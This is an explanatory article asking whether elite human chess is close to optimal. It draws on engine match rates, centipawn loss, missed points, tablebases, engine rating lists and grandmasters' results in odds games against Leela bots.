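# Whether human chess is near optimal: how often top players find the engine's move, and how much stronger play could be

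## How chess strength and move quality are measured

Chess has no dice and no hidden information, so every position has, in principle, a best result that each side can force. Nobody knows what perfect play from the starting position looks like or how close the best human players come to it. Chess engines, the programs that evaluate positions and choose moves, have made parts of that question measurable. An analyst can run a strong engine over a grandmaster's games and count how often the grandmaster played the engine's first choice. Top players do so in roughly six or more of every ten positions, and their average error is small. Yet the same engines are rated hundreds of points above any human. Much of the disagreement about how close the best players are to the limit of the game is over how to interpret these measurements. Some people take the high agreement as a sign that they have nearly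 reached it, while others take the rating gap as a sign that they are nowhere near it.

### Ratings and expected scores

An Elo rating, which takes its name from its inventor Arpad Elo, is a number inferred from game results. A win counts 1 point, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and a player's expected score is the average number of points per game against a given opponent. The usual form of the system links ratings to expected scores by one formula:

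expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. With equal ratings, d is 0, the power of ten is 1, and the expected score is 0.5. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, d is −200 and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so the expected score is 1/1.32, or 0.76. At 400 points above, it is 1/1.1, or 0.91. At 800 points above, it is 1/1.01, or 0.99, so the weaker player can expect one point in a hundred games. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table that differs slightly from the formula, giving 0.92 for a gap of 400 and 1.0 for any gap above 735.

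An expected score does not separate wins from draws. A score of 0.76 could mean 52 wins and 48 draws in a hundred games, or 76 wins and 24 losses. This matters most among very strong players, who draw often. The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. Few people would doubt which engine was better, but the winner's score is only 0.585, which the formula converts to a rating gap of about 60 points.

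The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, which is why FIDE describes the scale as "an arbitrary one". A rating is therefore meaningful only within a pool of players who have played one another. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who builds statistical tests for cheating at chess, illustrates this in his University at Buffalo course notes. If everyone in one isolated pocket of the world is 200 points underrated, ratings still work soundly inside the pocket, but comparing them with ratings outside it is misleading.

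People and engines have separate rating pools. FIDE rates people from games between people, and the engine lists rate programs from games between programs. Regan's slides for the University at Buffalo's *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* put Stockfish 16 at 3544, while human world champions have for decades had ratings around 2800. Engines are clearly stronger, but the difference of some 740 points has no exact meaning because the two ratings come from different pools. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has helped design several engines, argued in the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* that gaps on engine lists such as CCRL overstate the gaps on the human scale. He suspected that this happens because engine testers start games from randomized openings, whereas a weaker human can steer for a drawish one. The Stockfish developers consider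 a FIDE rating for their program almost impossible to establish, because a human would first have to draw and win at least a handful of games against it.

### How an engine arrives at its first move

An engine combines a search with an evaluation. In the simplest search, called minimax, the program lists its legal moves, then every reply to each, then every answer to each reply, down to a fixed depth counted in half-moves (one move by one side). The evaluation gives the position at the end of each line a number, positive if White stands better. The program then works backward from these numbers, assuming that White always picks the move leading to the highest number and Black the lowest. It searches to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on for as long as time allows.

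A full search to depth 9 would examine every line of nine half-moves, so it would find any forced checkmate in five moves. But a typical middlegame position offers 20 to 40 legal moves, and the Stockfish developers estimate that a full search would get no further than around depth 8, maybe 10, even at millions of positions per second. Their engine reaches depth 50 by ignoring most of the tree. It cuts off lines that look poor ("pruning"), searches other doubtful lines less deeply ("reductions"), and follows forcing moves such as checks beyond the nominal depth ("extensions"). At high depths, Stockfish 15.1 looks at about 1.5 moves per half-move on average. Because it skips so many lines, it sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that a full search would have found.

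Engines give their evaluations in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A score of +1.00 used to correspond fairly directly to being a pawn up. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, and its developers have rescaled the numbers so that +1.00 means a 50 per cent chance of winning a fast game against a copy of the engine. Other engines use different scales, so a move that loses 20 centipawns according to one may lose a different amount according to another.

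An engine's first choice depends on its version and settings. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish acquired its neural network in version 12 and dropped its older hand-written evaluation after version 15, so two releases can rank the same moves differently even if they search identically. Search settings can also change the choice. In the Lichess forum thread *why does stockfish say 1g3 is the best opening for white*, one user found that Stockfish's first choice was the Réti opening when it displayed one or two lines, 1.c4 when it displayed three, and 1.g3 when it displayed four or five. Another contributor pointed out that a single extra round of deepening can change the suggested move, and that running the search on several processor threads adds some randomness. All of these openings are playable, and when a position has several good moves, which one the engine ranks first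 is partly a matter of chance.

### Match rate, centipawn loss and scaled error

Analysts compare a player's moves with the engine's in a few standard ways, most of which draw partly on Regan and Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011). They wanted to rate players by the quality of their decisions, regardless of who won.

The match rate (Regan's "T1") is the share of counted moves on which the player chose the reference engine's first-listed move. A move that ties for best but is listed second counts as a miss, just as a blunder does. The match rate also uses a single reference engine. ChessBase (2022), a chess software company and news site, explains that its "engine correlation" figure counts a match if any of several engines picked the move, so a player who agrees with Stockfish on five moves out of ten might be credited with seven. Engine correlation percentages therefore should not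 be compared with match rates.

Average centipawn loss measures how much worse a player's moves are, on average, than the engine's first choices. For each counted move, the analyst subtracts the evaluation of the move played from the evaluation of the engine's first choice, both from the player's point of view, and then averages the differences. If the best move was worth +0.48 and the player chose one worth −0.27, the loss is 75 centipawns.

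Scaled error (Regan's "ASD", for average scaled difference) corrects for players' larger raw losses when the position is not level. In Regan's *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), strong grandmasters, rated around 2600, lost an average of 6 centipawns per move in level positions and 12 when they were three quarters of a pawn ahead. The raw figures would make them twice as inaccurate when ahead, so Regan shrinks each difference according to how far the position already is from level. In the version he and Haworth published, each small change in evaluation is multiplied by 1/(1 + x), where x is the distance from zero in pawns. Summing these changes gives a scaled size of ln((1 + b)/(1 + a)) for a slip from +b to +a, with both values positive, and ln(1 + a) for a slip from zero to −a.

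An invented stretch of ten counted moves shows how the measures differ. On six of them the player picks the engine's first choice. The other four go like this:

| Engine's first choice | Move played | Loss (centipawns) | Scaled loss (centipawns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.00 (a different move) | 0 | 0 |
| +0.20 | +0.10 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 0.00 | −0.50 | 50 | 40.5 |
| +2.50 | +2.00 | 50 | 15.4 |

The match rate is 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent. The losses add up to 110 centipawns, so the average centipawn loss is 11. The scaled losses add up to 64.6, so the average scaled error is about 6.5, or 0.065 in the pawn units that Regan uses. The two half-pawn slips count equally in the raw average, but in the scaled average the slip from a level position counts more than twice as much as the slip from a winning one. The tied move in the top row lost no centipawns, but it lowered the match rate as much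 as either slip did.

The logic behind the scaling also explains why analysts exclude some moves. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a paper on chess commentary by language models, notes that giving up 100 centipawns in a level position can turn a draw into a loss, while the same concession in an overwhelmingly won position changes nothing. A player who is a rook ahead and chooses a safe way to win has not made a meaningful mistake. Regan and Haworth therefore excluded positions in which either side was more than three pawns ahead. They also skipped the first eight turns of every game, because grandmasters know the openings by heart and often prepare them with an engine, and a remembered move reveals little about what the player can find at the board. They left out moves that merely repeated a position as well. Regan estimates that this leaves roughly 3,000 moves from the hundred or so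 games a top player plays in a year.

Any of these figures should be reported with the engine settings used. Regan and Haworth ran the engine Rybka 3 to depth 13. More recent work, described in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+* notes, uses Stockfish 16 to a depth of at least 20 and caps any single blunder at four pawns when computing the raw average. The display mode also affects match rates. According to the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025), they are 2 to 3 per cent higher when the engine computes only its best line than when it computes several.

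### Game value, perfect play and tablebases

Centipawns are an engine's estimate, but each position also has an exact game value, which is the win, draw or loss that follows if both sides play perfectly from there. Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, showed in 1913 that in a game like chess either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. One can define the value by working backwards from checkmate, which is a loss for the checkmated player. A position is a win for the side to move if at least one move leads to a lost position for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a won position for the opponent. All other positions are draws.

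Perfect play never worsens the game value, which means it never turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that avoids these errors is perfect even if it lowers the engine's evaluation by 80 centipawns, and most positions have several perfect moves. An article on Lichess, a free chess server, illustrates this with a drawn endgame in which White is pressing and Black holds a fortress. If White gives up the queen for a rook, the position is still a draw, so the trade counts as perfect play. No strong player would make it, though, because keeping the queen gives a tired opponent more chances to go wrong.

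A tablebase lists the value of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, kings included. Programmers compute it by the backward method just described, starting from checkmates, and complete tables now reach seven pieces. Lichess' *Op1* gives the number of legal seven-piece positions as about 4.2 × 10^14 and of eight-piece positions as about 3.8 × 10^16, nearly a hundred times more. The article describes complete eight-piece tables as "not on the horizon" but announces a partial one, limited to positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other on the same file. This table covers only 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that come up in real games.

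Tablebases can settle whether a human move was correct, regardless of an engine's evaluation. In 1976 Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi, both among the best players of their time, drew an endgame that the new table lists as a win for White. In one position from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black had only one drawing move, and analysts took about thirty years to establish that there were no others.

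Chess starts with 32 pieces, too many for a complete solution so far, and nobody expects one soon. Most experts believe that the starting position is a draw. Wilhelm Steinitz, the nineteenth-century world champion, already called this the accepted view. The Stockfish developers report that top engines of similar strength now draw nearly all their games from the starting position or any balanced opening. This is strong evidence that the starting position is a draw, but not proof, because two engines could make the same errors.

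### Three meanings of "near optimal"

"Near optimal" can refer to results, rating or human potential, and a player could be near optimal in one sense but far from it in the others.

Play is near optimal in results if it rarely turns a won position into a draw or loss, or a drawn position into a loss. Analysts can check this directly with tablebases in simple endgames, but elsewhere they have to trust a deep engine search to tell a harmless inaccuracy from a losing one.

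A player is near optimal in rating if they are close enough to the strongest possible player on the Elo scale to score against it. In the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan proposes calling a way of playing "top-class" if its expected score is at least 0.25 against every possible opponent. By the Elo formula, a score of 0.25 corresponds to a deficit of about 190 points. The definition covers opponents who are good at provoking mistakes as well as those who merely avoid making them, so meeting it takes more than a draw against one particular perfect player.

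These two standards can diverge widely. Suppose that chess is a draw, and that a player makes 40 moves a game and errs on one move in a hundred, where an error turns the draw into a loss. Against an opponent who never errs, the player draws about 67 per cent of games and loses the rest, for an average score of 0.33 and a deficit of about 120 rating points. If the player errs on one move in twenty, 95 per cent of the moves are still perfect, but the score falls to 0.06 and the deficit grows to about 465 points. A player who rarely errs on any one move can still lose often, because one error in 40 moves is enough to lose the game.

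Human chess is near optimal if players have little room left to improve, given what a person can calculate and remember in a few hours at the board. This can be judged by whether the quality of top play has kept rising over the decades and whether training with engines still helps. An engine's rating has little bearing on it, because the best players could be as good as people will ever get and still lose every game to a machine. They could also do well against perfect play and still have a century of improvement ahead.

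## The case that the best human players are close to the limit

The case for near-optimal human chess rests on the small errors and frequent draws of the best grandmasters. They give up only a few hundredths of a pawn per move on average. In many of their games an engine would label no move a mistake, and most of their slow games against each other end in draws. If the starting position is a draw, as most experts believe, then a drawn game may contain no move that changed the theoretical result. In such a game both players did as well as a perfect player could have done against perfect replies, even if an engine rates other moves higher. On this view, an engine's extra strength lies mostly in provoking errors, and a player who hardly ever makes a decisive one would rarely lose even to a perfect opponent.

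### Accuracy in world championship games

World championship matches offer some of the best evidence, because they pair very strong players and give them hours to think. All twelve classical (slow) games in the 2018 match between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana were draws. Carron (2018), in *Chess Fans Booed This Year's World Championship, but Computers Cheered*, ran more than 82,000 moves from title matches through Stockfish and found an average centipawn loss below 10 for the 2018 match. Anbarci and Ismail (2022), in *AI-powered mechanisms as judges*, used Stockfish 16 at depth 20 and got 4.13 for Carlsen and 4.24 for Caruana, which adds up to about 2.3 pawns per game for each player.

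The widest comparison of champions by centipawn loss comes from Lichess. cynosureChess's *Exact, Exacting*, published a few days into the 2021 match between Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, covered every title game since 1886. The Lichess team analyzed the games with Stockfish 14, then the site's engine for post-game analysis, apparently at a depth of about 20. By this measure, the third game of the 2021 match was the most accurate in championship history, with an average loss per move of 2 centipawns for Carlsen and 3 for Nepomniachtchi.

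The study also found that play improved over a long period. In some nineteenth-century games, the two players' average losses add up to more than 200 centipawns, which is worse than in many one-minute games between club players today. Emanuel Lasker and José Raúl Capablanca, champions in the early twentieth century, played close to the level of later champions from before the computer era. Average losses fell again from about 2007, as players learned to train with engines.

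Some of the figures for older games may understate the players' accuracy. In the comments on Lichess' *Exact, Exacting*, one reader reported that the data had the wrong moves for the ninth game of the 1957 match, which made Mikhail Botvinnik appear to overlook a rook. Carron had used the same sequence to illustrate how imprecise play used to be.

The modern figures have other problems. As cynosureChess points out, the most accurate games were generally short. They followed well-studied openings, the players exchanged pieces early, and the endgames were usually such clear draws that all the moves were equally good. Players also prepare with Stockfish, so it tends to rate their moves highly. With an older version, the 2018 match might have scored as the most accurate. Limited search depth can instead make play look less accurate than it was, because a move that looks wrong at depth 20 may turn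 out to be good at depth 45.

The record-setting accuracy of 2021 did not last, either. The first five games were draws, and Carlsen won the sixth in 136 moves. Nepomniachtchi then blundered in games 8, 9 and 11, and the evaluations charted in ChessBase's *Statistics and numbers* jump sharply in Carlsen's favour in those games. Carlsen won the match 7.5–3.5. The average from the first three games is therefore a poor measure of how either player performed over the whole match.

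### Counting missed points instead of centipawns

Mehmet Ismail, one of the two economists behind the 2018 figures, has proposed a measure closer to game value. For each move, he uses the engine's win, draw and loss probabilities to calculate the expected score after the engine's first choice and after the move played. The difference is the number of points the player missed. Turning a drawn position into a lost one counts as 0.5 missed points, and turning a won position into a lost one counts as 1. Ismail adds up the missed points over a game without dividing by the number of moves, so a player cannot improve the figure by shuffling pieces in a dead draw.

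Ismail (2023), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, gives these averages for world champions in their title matches:

| Champion | Missed points per game | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm Steinitz | 1.30 | 115 |
| Max Euwe | 1.13 | 63 |
| Mikhail Tal | 1.11 | 42 |
| Garry Kasparov | 0.52 | 197 |
| Magnus Carlsen | 0.41 | 56 |
| Viswanathan Anand | 0.40 | 88 |

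The 2024 match, in which Gukesh Dommaraju won the title from Ding Liren, was about as accurate as Carlsen's and Anand's matches. *Discussion about the level of play at the World Championship match* (Cmiel, 2025) reports Ismail's figures for the first twelve games, again from Stockfish at depth 20. Both players averaged about 0.4 missed points per game, which made the match the second most accurate in history up to that point, behind Kasparov against Anand in 1995.

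These numbers make human play look worse than a loss of 4 centipawns per move does. The average total of 0.4 points per game is close to the 0.5 points a player loses by turning a drawn position into a lost one. Some of that total, however, comes from mistakes that may never have changed the result under perfect play. A move that raises the chance of losing a drawn position from 5 to 15 per cent in games between engines loses 0.05 points, even if perfect defence would still hold the draw.

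Games with similar average accuracy can differ greatly in how many points the players missed. In the 2024 match, the players scored about 96 per cent on a common accuracy scale in both game 2 and game 7, and both games were draws. But they missed only 0.07 points in game 2, compared with 1.00 in game 7, which is equivalent to turning a won position into a loss. Game 7 was much longer, and its many easy moves raised the percentage.

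### Flawless games and draws

Individual games without a visible mistake are easy to find. At the 2022 Sinquefield Cup, an elite tournament, ChessBase found one game in which Wesley So matched an engine on every counted move, and three in which Levon Aronian matched on more than 90 per cent. A check of about 150 games from 1999 and 2000 found several more perfect scores. These are engine correlation figures, so they are higher than match rates. They also vary widely, and Carlsen, then world champion, scored only 37 per cent in one game at the same tournament.

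Perfect scores from a single engine are less impressive than they sound. PedroPinhata's *5 Perfect Chess Games Played By Humans That Would Make Stockfish Proud* lists five games in which the winner scored 100 on Chess.com's accuracy scale with Stockfish 15 at depth 30. One was a 13-move blitz game (a few minutes per player), and another was probably not a real game. Carlsen's average accuracy in blitz over the previous year was 88.76.

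Draw rates are stronger evidence because they depend on game results rather than an engine's evaluations. Three quarters of the games in the 1886 title match were decisive, compared with fewer than a quarter of the classical games in Carlsen's five title matches. In *Lengthy Correspondence*, the grandmaster McShane (2022) attributes the change to skill rather than style, since modern players make far fewer mistakes.

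Regan made a strong case for this after Anand's 2012 title match against Boris Gelfand, in which ten of the twelve classical games were draws. In *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012), he used a statistical model to estimate each player's rating from the quality of his moves alone. The estimates were 3002 for Anand and 2920 for Gelfand, about 200 points above their actual ratings and the highest standard he had measured in human play. He noted that almost everyone expects a perfectly played game to end in a draw, and that a few small slips would not change the result. He thought perfect play might be only a few hundred rating points higher.

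But Regan himself attributed most of the 200 points to preparation. The players had worked out many of their moves at home with computers, often to move 20 or beyond, and they agreed to seven of the draws before move 30. Only 495 moves from the twelve games met his criteria for counting. The match was decided by four rapid games, with about a quarter of the thinking time. On the 377 moves that counted from those games, the two players' combined figure was 2710, roughly their usual level in slow games over the previous year. Regan also observed that engines of similar measured quality drew far less often than Anand and Gelfand had.

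Draws are also less common outside matches between close rivals. In his first year as champion, Gukesh drew about 49 per cent of his 61 classical games, according to *170 games in 365 days* (Nair, 2025). He faced a wider range of opponents than he would in a title match, and lost some games to players rated well below him.

A draw can contain serious errors if the players take turns making them. In game 8 of the 2024 world championship match, Gukesh had a commanding position with two far-advanced pawns. Defector's *Gukesh D Unleashed The Zugzwang To Become The Youngest World Chess Champion* describes how he then found the right square for a knight but moved the wrong knight there, which lost his whole advantage. The game ended in a draw. If perfect play leads to a draw, every decisive game contains at least one error that changed the theoretical result, but a drawn game may contain none or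 several. The draw rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of games without such errors.

### How errors per move add up over a game

The earlier example of a player who errs on one move in a hundred extends to other error rates and longer games. If a player keeps the game value with probability p on every move, independently of the other moves, the chance of getting through n moves without an error is p^n:

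| Chance of keeping the game value on each move | 40 moves | 80 moves | 136 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 67% | 45% | 25% |
| 0.995 | 82% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.999 | 96% | 92% | 87% |

In a typical game, each player makes 40 moves, for a total of 80. The last column covers one player's moves in a game as long as Carlsen's 136-move win in 2021.

If top players belong in the second or third row, there is a strong case that they are near the limit in rating as well as in results. A player who avoids a losing mistake in 82 per cent of games draws those and loses the rest, scoring 0.41 per game against an opponent who never errs. The Elo formula puts that player only about 65 points behind. At 96 per cent, the gap is about 14 points.

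We cannot tell from average centipawn loss which row is right. An average loss of 5 centipawns over 40 moves, or 200 in total, could come from 40 harmless slips of 5 centipawns each, or from 39 perfect moves and one two-pawn blunder that loses the game.

The draw rate gives a rough upper limit on p. If three quarters of title games were flawless, which is about the most that the results of Carlsen's matches allow, and each game had 80 moves, then p would be about 0.996. That is one error in roughly 280 moves, and a player would get through 40 moves without an error in about 87 per cent of games. Missed points suggest a lower p. If all of the 0.4 points per game came from half-point errors, each player would make 0.8 of them per game, or one in every 50 moves. Then p would be 0.98, and a player would get through 40 moves without an error in only 45 per cent of games. The first estimate is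 too generous because some draws contain errors, and the second is probably too harsh because many slips don't change the game's value. The true value likely lies between them, which is a wide range.

### Quiet positions and undemanding opponents

Treating every move as equally risky also hides the argument's most important weakness, which is that the number of difficult positions a grandmaster faces depends partly on the opponent. In most positions a grandmaster is very unlikely to err, because several moves hold the balance or the only sensible move is obvious. Errors come in the few positions that pose a real problem.

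Suppose that a player never errs on easy moves and errs on 2 per cent of hard ones. In a game with 30 easy moves and 10 hard ones, the chance of making no errors is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent, the same as for someone with a 99.5 per cent chance of avoiding an error on every move. A more demanding opponent might make 20 of the 40 moves hard. The chance of making no errors then falls to about 67 per cent, equivalent to 99 per cent on every move, although the player's skill has not changed. A very strong opponent would probably also make the hard moves harder. An error rate from games between people therefore cannot be applied directly to games against a much stronger player.

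The champions' records are consistent with this. Ismail found that Carlsen missed 0.41 points per game in title matches, but 0.66 across 1,187 games in a broader set of elite events. His title opponents were hardly weaker than the rest, so the difference is more likely due to heavier preparation and more cautious play in title matches, and to some early games in the larger set from before his peak. Ismail also found that Bobby Fischer missed 0.75 points per game in elite events, more than Carlsen or Kasparov, yet matched them on a combined measure of results and accuracy. Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves drew more mistakes from his opponents.

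Time pressure and fatigue also make errors cluster. In game 5 of the 2026 title match, Gukesh had neutralized most of his challenger Javokhir Sindarov's advantage but had used a lot of time. The game seemed headed for another draw until move 31, when Gukesh, with only a few minutes left, offered a queen exchange that led to a lost endgame, as ETV Bharat's *World Chess Championship* (2026) reports.

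### Why a draw may be enough

Defenders of the case can accept all of this and still reply that a draw is worth half a point however a player gets it. If the starting position is a draw, even a perfect opponent cannot force a win. A player who avoids hard problems by exchanging queens and steering clear of complications has held the draw just as well as one who finds twenty brilliant defensive moves. Choosing positions that are easy to play is part of chess skill, so it would be odd to discount a player's low error rate because it came from choosing such positions.

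Strong players describe their aims in similar terms. McShane (2024), in *Dropping the golden apple*, argues that steadily finding decent moves wins more games than perfectionism with an occasional blunder. Some losses also come from declining a draw. In game 6 of the 2026 match, Gukesh could have repeated moves, but he played on and lost in 25 moves. According to ETV Bharat's *Game 6 Gukesh vs Sindarov* (2026), he said afterwards that he could "repeat and go home" but saw no sense in playing safe before the last game.

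The defenders' best example is Vladimir Kramnik's victory over Kasparov in their 2000 title match. Kramnik used the Berlin Defence, an opening in which the queens can come off the board by move 8, in four games and drew all four. The exchanges left Kasparov, perhaps the strongest player in history, without his main attacking piece. But Kasparov could have kept the queens on. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* points out that he chose to exchange them each time. The defenders' reply works only as long as the weaker player can keep the game simple, and a stronger opponent has good reason to prevent that.

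## The case that the best human players are far from the limit

The main argument is that the strongest possible player must be at least as strong as any existing player. If engines beat the best humans by a wide margin, then humans are at least that far below the limit, wherever it lies. A player who never makes a move that worsens the theoretical result would score at least half the points against any opponent if the two alternate colors, so no engine could beat them in a long match. Such a player might take fewer points off humans than Stockfish does if they made no effort to provoke mistakes, but the strongest possible player would play perfectly and also provoke mistakes.

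Engines also have weaknesses, so the limit is higher still. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives a constructed position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through, and Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. A beginner can see this, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The Spectator describes a position that Stockfish rated as almost certainly won for White, although Leela Chess Zero, another top engine, had already found a strong defence.

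### The rating gap and its calibration

Carlsen's peak FIDE rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached. CCRL (2026), a group of engine testers, ranked Stockfish 17.1 first on its blitz list of 16 May 2026, at 3792, running on eight processors with two minutes per side plus one second per move. A second testing group, *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026), ranked the newer Stockfish 18 fourth on 15 February 2026, at 3612, running on one processor with ten minutes per side plus five seconds per move.

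Lists have disagreed even about engines of the same period. Regan's *Truth From Zero?* (2017) notes that in December 2017 the list for TCEC, an engine championship, had Stockfish at 3226, while CCRL had its leaders, including a version of Stockfish, above 3400. The Elo formula turns these ratings into the following predictions for a human rated 2882:

| List | Engine's rating | Gap | Human's expected score |
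|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL blitz, May 2026 | 3792 | 910 | 0.005 |
| CEGT, February 2026 | 3612 | 730 | 0.015 |
| CCRL, December 2017 | 3400 | 518 | 0.05 |
| TCEC, December 2017 | 3226 | 344 | 0.12 |

Carlsen at his peak could expect about one draw in 95 games and no wins on the first line, and 12 points in a hundred games on the last. The engines of 2017 were weaker than today's, but that does not explain why the human's expected score is more than twice as high on one of the two December 2017 lists as on the other. Regan thought the TCEC ratings matched the human scale better. An engine's rating on one scale therefore cannot refute an estimate of the limit on another.

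The engine lists are poorly anchored to human ratings because they contain no humans. CCRL's blitz list is based on nearly two million games among 2,782 programs, and Stockfish's opponents were on average only 76 points weaker than it was. Stockfish's rating is connected to human players only through a long chain of weaker and weaker programs, and small biases at each link can add up to a large one.

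The rating gap between engines also depends on the software that computes it. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman observed that the CCRL and CEGT lists roughly agree around 3500, but that CCRL rates engines at the level of strong human amateurs some 200 to 250 points higher, and so closer to the top. He attributed the difference to the rating programs, BayesElo and Ordo. In the thread *CCRL question re bayeselo*, he objected that BayesElo assumes the same underlying tendency to draw at every level. On CCRL's blitz list, the ten leading engines drew between 75 and 90 per cent of their games, while engines rated near 2500 drew about a quarter. This effect could make CCRL's gap too small, whereas Kaufman had earlier suspected that engine lists exaggerate gaps on the human scale, so the error could run in either direction.

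Starting positions also affect an engine's rating, even when the engine itself is unchanged. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and 264 points lower, at 3829, in a related variant called Chess324.

Despite these problems, only an enormous error could eliminate the gap. If CCRL's list overstated the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish by a factor of two, the true gap would be 455 rating points, and Carlsen could still expect to score only about 7 points in a hundred games.

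Machines lead people by less in chess than in Go or shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Regan compared programs that DeepMind presented in 2017. AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 1,500 points above the best humans in Go, and AlphaZero had a similar lead in shogi, but AlphaZero's lead in chess was under 700. Regan attributes the difference to the many draws in chess, which hold down the stronger side's rating. If so, the smaller lead need not mean that humans are near the limit.

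### Games at odds

Odds games avoid the problem of matching two rating scales, because the human and the engine play each other directly. If a match is even when the engine starts without a knight, the human needs an extra knight to make up for weaker play under those conditions.

Odds games also provide evidence of human errors. A human who starts with an extra knight or rook almost certainly has a theoretical win, although nobody has proved it. If so, any game the human fails to win must contain at least one human error that changed the theoretical result. Draws from the normal starting position don't provide this evidence, because they may contain no errors.

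In November 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, despite starting two pawns down. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* mentions this match without giving the score or the time control, so it is weaker evidence than the better documented games that followed. Most of those games involve bots based on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural-network engine that volunteers adapted to play with pieces missing. By December 2025 these bots had played more than a million games on Lichess.

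Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results of the first two matches below, which were against grandmasters with almost identical ratings. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the Nakamura scores. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the results in the next two rows, and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives those in the last. Times are per player, and the seconds are added after each move.

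| Human side | Leela's handicap | Time | Score (human–Leela) |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 sec | 7–3 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 sec | 4.5–9.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 2–14 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 sec | 4.5–9.5 |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 sec | 14.5–44.5 |
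| Club event in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 sec | 9–22 |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 sec | 20–14 |

The top-50 grandmasters won only 9 of their 59 games with an extra rook. If an extra rook is a winning advantage, they made at least one error that gave up a won position in each of the other 50. Nakamura had White in eight of his fourteen rook-odds games, which made his advantage slightly larger, and he was surprised to lose the match. He had also drawn a match at queen odds in bullet chess, an even faster form of the game.

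Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win more games than they lost against a bot that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Grandmasters and international masters (the title below grandmaster) played most of the more than 400 games at three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Xiong came out ahead, and he had a losing record on his first day. The next best was Felix Xie, an international master, who lost 25–32. Kaufman estimated the bot's performance at 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale and 3036 on the scale of Chess.com, another online chess server.

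Kaufman tunes the bots and runs them on his home computers, so he is not a neutral source. But the games took place on a public server, and the Jerusalem report links to the individual games, so anyone can check those results.

### How a bot wins from a lost position

In a theoretically lost position, every legal move still loses against perfect play, so every move counts as perfect. A player who starts a rook down therefore can't use that definition to choose a move, and the useful way to compare moves is by how likely the opponent is to go wrong after each one.

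An ordinary engine ignores this because its search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. Suppose it has to choose between two losing moves. The first gives up a rook, after which a human opponent would win 98 per cent of games and lose the rest. The second allows a forced checkmate that the opponent would find 70 per cent of the time, with even chances if the opponent misses it. The first move has an expected score of 0.02 and the second 0.15 (30 per cent of 0.5). A standard engine would choose the first, because it rates being a rook down above being checkmated.

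In the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), a reader asked why a king move that allowed a forced mate should count as better than a move that gave up a rook. Kaufman replied that giving up the rook was like resigning, whereas even a grandmaster might miss the mate. If two moves are equally good against perfect play, he considered the better one to be whichever has the higher expected result against the actual opponent.

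The Leela developers built this preference into their bot in two stages. The version that lost to Navara used a strong regular network with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker and avoid lines that lead to easy play. The version that beat Liang used a network trained specifically for odds games. Navara's 70 per cent score corresponds to a rating about 147 points above the bot's, and Liang's 32 per cent to one about 130 points below. These results suggest that the change added roughly 275 points, but they come from only 24 games against two players. According to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, nobody had made an even score against the bot before Liang's match. An anonymous Israeli grandmaster had come close, losing 4.5–5.5 in games of 20 minutes plus five seconds per move.

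The bots keep the position complicated and avoid the exchanges that would make an extra piece decisive, sometimes sacrificing more material to do so. The queen-for-knight bot often aimed for closed positions, where its opponents couldn't find a way to win without giving some material back. Players who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average, and it is hard to avoid mistakes for that long with one second added per move.

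Rook-odds games test whether the weaker player can keep the game simple. A player with an extra rook benefits from exchanging pieces and usually knows it. In Jerusalem, the players who won simplified into winning endgames, but most players could not, even with 90 minutes on the clock. Leela's 18 wins at rook odds came mostly from deep tactics that masters can usually find, given enough time.

No one in Jerusalem won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 per cent on Lichess' scale, while some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. This is partly due to how accuracy is measured, because a player who never lets a winning position slip will score high. But the losing scores also show that a player can have a high average and still make a few moves that lose the game.

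### Amateurs against an unmodified engine

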